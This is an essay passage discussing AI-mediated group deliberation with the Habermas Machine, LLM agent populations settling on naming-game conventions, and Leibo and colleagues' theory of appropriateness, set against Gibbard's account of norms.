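Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. A group that divides four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a group that divides three to two scores 20. In the three main sets of groups, the average rose by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five can move the score by 40 points, so the rise is roughly equivalent to one member joining the majority in one group out of five. In one of the three sets, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

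Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change. So learning what others thought does not by itself explain why opinions converged in the mediated groups. Opinions also converged when groups preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, which suggests that the procedure may matter more than who carries it out.

The machine's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching the minorities' average share of 29 percent in divided groups. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. People's views still moved toward the majority somewhat more often than toward the minority.

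The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent. Opinions on Brexit did not shift. Tessler and colleagues tested whether bias in the machine's statements had shifted the groups' views and found no statistically significant link. However, the estimate was positive and the test covered only this assembly, so some influence remains possible.

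### Mediator or messenger

The machine doesn't just pass on what people write; it chooses among many ways of combining their opinions, and the choice of words can affect whether people agree. The group whose members simply read each other's opinions ended up as divided as before.

The machine does less than a participant, though, because it doesn't defend what it puts forward. If Cara asks why the draft doesn't mention a nurse, the machine produces another draft instead of arguing that a nurse would cost too much. How much her objection changes the draft depends on how the system predicts the three siblings will rank the result, not on whether the objection is good. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. *Democratic AI Is Possible* (2024) similarly notes that the machine doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground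 among people who are already informed.

The members also make no demands on one another. Suppose Tom and his flatmates had used the machine to discuss lying, and Priya had written that Tom got his little brother to deceive the landlord. The next draft might have included the principle that honesty should extend to what we ask others to say for us, and Tom could have endorsed it without explaining himself. But he might also have written more frankly than he would have spoken in front of Priya. Private mediation therefore reduces self-censorship, as Gibbard's unconstrained discussion requires, but removes most of the pressure to be consistent.

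According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. Volpe reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion, not as a goal to organize discussion around. Palomo Hernández argued in the same year that a designer who chooses what to optimize, which data to train on and how to combine preferences has already decided what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, calls for AI to support the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues concede in their follow-up that people who never meet may not develop trust, empathy or reciprocity. They leave open whether people need these to reach a good proposal or to stand by it afterwards.

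The follow-up also warns that people may misreport their opinions to get a better result. If Ben worked out that the machine gives extra weight to dissenters, he could write a furious objection to paying for anything. Anna has known him for forty years and would recognize the bluff, but the machine would have only his paragraph to go on. People in the experiments had little to gain by bluffing, because the groups made no real decisions. Tessler and colleagues list as an open question whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real.

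They also discuss how to include many more people. A thousand residents could sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten. The system would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Each resident could check how the system had treated their own table's statement at the next level. The researchers worry that the final text might be too bland to mean much, and that nobody could easily tell whether the system had invented some of the opinions in it.

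People would still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) treats this as the main remaining limit and proposes delegating the deliberation to AI representatives. If Anna, Ben and Cara each sent one, the AIs would do the arguing as well as the drafting. The siblings might get a text sooner, but they would not have heard each other's reasons, and Ben would not have had to answer Anna about her job.

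### Agreeing on a text

When the siblings endorse the statement about the cleaner, they might mean that it is a fair summary of a discussion in which they still disagree, or that they are willing to act on it. Or they might mean that they accept the norm it states, in which case they would defend it to an aunt who thinks it unfair, and Ben would feel uneasy when he missed a payment.

Tessler and colleagues use "common ground" in the second sense, to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. Gibbard draws on the same idea from Stalnaker. But the groups in the experiments broke up when the session ended, whereas Tom and his flatmates go on living together after they agree that lying is wrong, and somebody will eventually remind him of the agreement.

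In surveys, participants said on two-thirds of the rounds that the group's statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had first written. On 60 percent of rounds, they said that their view had not changed. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so on at least a quarter of rounds a participant said both. In those cases, the machine's statement apparently expressed what participants already thought better than they had. That is useful, because people can't coordinate on an opinion until someone has put it into words, but it isn't a case of people working out a new norm together.

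Nobody measured whether the statements governed what people did later. Most of the topics were national policies, which a participant can affect only by voting or campaigning. Disputes in shared houses or on allotments would make a better test. Researchers could return after six months to see whether people followed the statement, criticized those who didn't, and could still say why they had agreed to it. The effects of AI persuasion had mostly faded after six months, and the effects of mediation may fade too, though people who still lived together would have reasons to remember.

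An agreed text can also work when not everyone accepts the norm it states. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some people may endorse a statement they partly disagree with because they think the process was fair. Those people do accept another norm, that one should abide by the results of a fair procedure. The vegetarian and her parents could keep a mediated truce about Sunday lunch for that reason, while still thinking each other wrong about meat.

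### Models that settle on a name

In mediation, people still decide what they accept. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studies groups made up only of LLM agents. The agents play the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. In each round the experimenters pick two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from the same list without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. An agent remembers only its last five rounds. It doesn't know that it belongs to a population, and it isn't rewarded for getting the whole population to agree.

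Each population consisted of copies of one language model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama, all since replaced by newer models. Most populations had 24 agents choosing from ten letters. If all ten letters are equally popular, two agents match one time in ten and average −35 points (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50). Yet every population came to use a single letter, and with three of the models this took only about fifteen rounds. Larger populations of up to 200 agents also reached consensus.

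Suppose agents choose between two letters, Q and M, and 60 percent happen to say M. An agent that says M then averages (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 50) = 40 points, and one that says Q averages (0.4 × 100) − (0.6 × 50) = 10. The agents needn't calculate these averages. In the Llama 3.1 data, an agent whose first letter had matched repeated it 99.4 percent of the time, and one whose first letter had failed switched 97.3 percent of the time. M succeeds more often, so more agents keep it, and its lead grows until nobody says Q.

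M won more often than the expected half of the time, even though the agents showed no significant preference when they had no memory. Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 percent of first moves, a difference from half that could easily be chance, but by the third move it chose M 56.3 percent of the time. This happened because of how it responded to mixed experiences. After failing with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M in 85 percent of cases, but after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q in only 45 percent.

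Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because testing an isolated agent's first choice doesn't reveal it. The name is slightly misleading, since each agent responds unevenly to failure, and an experimenter could find this by giving a single agent an invented history. But nobody would know which histories to try without watching the population. The bias is a practical concern for anyone who plans to let AI representatives negotiate. If Anna, Ben and Cara all used copies of the same model, their representatives might drift toward one arrangement for reasons unrelated to the siblings.

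The researchers then tried to overturn the conventions. They started with a population that had only ever said one letter and added committed agents that always said the other. Once there were enough of these agents, everyone else switched. The share needed varied widely. One committed agent in a population of 48, or 2 percent, was enough in one case with Llama 3, while one case with Llama 2 required 67 percent. A favoured letter was harder to dislodge than an unfavoured one, and Llama 3.1 abandoned its unfavoured letter without any committed agents. In a similar experiment with human players, which the researchers cite, the tipping point was about 25 percent.

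Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models may recognize the naming game from their training data and reproduce its well-known result. That could explain why the populations reach consensus, but it doesn't obviously explain why different models favour different letters or why the tipping points vary so much. Ashery and colleagues name mixed groups of people and models as a next step. Such groups would show whether people adopt a convention that the models favour, and whether a few chatbots that never switch could change a human group's convention as easily as they did in groups of Llama 3 models.

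### What a convention lacks

In Lewis's sense, a convention is a regularity that each person prefers to follow as long as the others do. Saying M is a convention, and so is the rule in Oberlin that the original caller calls back when a call is cut off. If an agent says Q when everyone else says M, it and its partner both lose 50 points. The partner doesn't resent this or tell the agent that it ought to have said M, and no third agent hears about the mismatch and avoids the agent that said Q.

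The agents in the committed minority gave no reasons for their letter. They repeated it until the others did better by matching them than by resisting. This is a sensible way for a letter to change, since no letter is worth defending. By contrast, if a quarter of the people in a town started lying to their landlords, the others might eventually copy them, but many would first object, warn their friends and demand an explanation, and some would still think it wrong after everyone they knew was doing it.

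People also answer differently when someone asks them to imagine a change. A woman in Oberlin will readily say that if everyone expected the other person to ring back, she should go along with that, but Priya won't say that if everyone approved of lying to landlords, Tom would have done nothing wrong. This difference helps tell the cases apart, but not perfectly. The villagers who close their shops for a week after a death may agree that they could open if the village dropped the custom. While the custom lasts, though, they avow it and demand it of each other, so they have a convention and also accept a norm that requires them to keep it.

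The naming game is evidence that models can coordinate as residents of Oberlin did, and perhaps faster. The experiment couldn't provide evidence that they accept norms together, because the agents could only exchange single letters.

### Norms without argument

Someone might reply that openly endorsing and defending norms is optional, and that most human norms work much as the letter M does. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) defend a theory along these lines in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They adopt Ruth Millikan's notion of a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. On this view, if someone edited a man's memories so that he remembered everybody always answering the telephone with "duck duck duck", he would start answering it that way too.

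They then define a sanction as anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval, such as a compliment, a frown or a piece of gossip. They call a behavior normative when a pattern of sanctions encourages it and that pattern is itself a convention across much of a society, including among strangers. People can learn from sanctions they don't experience personally. A man who hears his friends mock a colleague for leaving no tip learns something about tipping, whether or not the colleague ever finds out.

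Leibo and colleagues hold that people mostly apply such norms by recognition. In their account, a person decides what to do much as a language model continues a text, by completing a pattern in a likely way. They call norms implicit when people can't put them into exact words, such as how close to stand to someone. These resemble the norms that Gibbard says people internalize. Explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, are ones that people can state and reason from. Someone who has just learned a new card game has only the stated rules to go on. But Leibo and colleagues think that implicit norms usually prevail over explicit ones when nobody is watching, and that arguments rarely change them.

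They conclude that a society doesn't need shared values. They reject the idea that people have a common goal underneath their disagreements and would discover it if they understood each other, and they cite the Habermas Machine paper when describing this idea. In their view, societies contain disagreements that no argument will resolve, and stay together through norms, courts, legislatures and other means of settling conflicts. The citation is a little harsh, since Tessler and colleagues expect people to still hold different views after mediation, and a text that opponents can both live with is one way to settle a conflict.

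Gibbard can accept more of this than one might expect. He also asks how people with different norms can live together, and allows for truces. In Milgram's experiments, an implicit norm of politeness overrode a norm the obedient subjects could have stated. The main dispute is over how much argument can change people's norms. Leibo and colleagues rely on Haidt's studies of people who condemn a harmless act, such as eating a pet dog that has already died, and can't say what is wrong with it. These people keep their verdict after their reasons fail, which is awkward for anyone who thinks discussion governs feeling. But they also search for reasons, give up those that conflict with the story, and laugh or stammer when they run out. They act as if they owed the interviewer a justification. Someone who stands farther away than a visitor would like isn't embarrassed in this way when they can't explain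 the distance. Leibo and colleagues could reply that giving reasons is another convention people learn through approval and disapproval. That may be so, but once people have learned it, a good question can make them drop a norm that everyone around them still rewards.

The theory has more trouble explaining people who condemn what their community approves of. Leibo and colleagues say that to call something moral is to assert that the community approves of it, and that the assertion works as a sanction. When William Lloyd Garrison called slavery wrong, he knew that much of his country approved of it. On this account, he was either saying something false about the United States or speaking for a smaller community that already agreed with him. On Gibbard's simpler explanation, Garrison was expressing a norm he accepted and demanding that others accept it. Leibo and colleagues do describe how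 such demands succeed, with new laws and collective action changing which behavior people reward and habits following, but they don't explain what Garrison thought he was saying.

Both theories agree that the populations in the naming game have a convention but no norm. By Leibo and colleagues' definition, this is because the agents lose points under the rules of the game, not because any agent disapproves. Researchers could let agents criticize each other's letters and pass the criticism on. If agents began to rebuke strangers for saying Q, and newcomers learned to do the same, the population would have a norm by that definition. Gibbard would also want to know whether a rebuked agent could ask what was wrong with Q, and whether the others would stop rebuking it if none of them had an answer.
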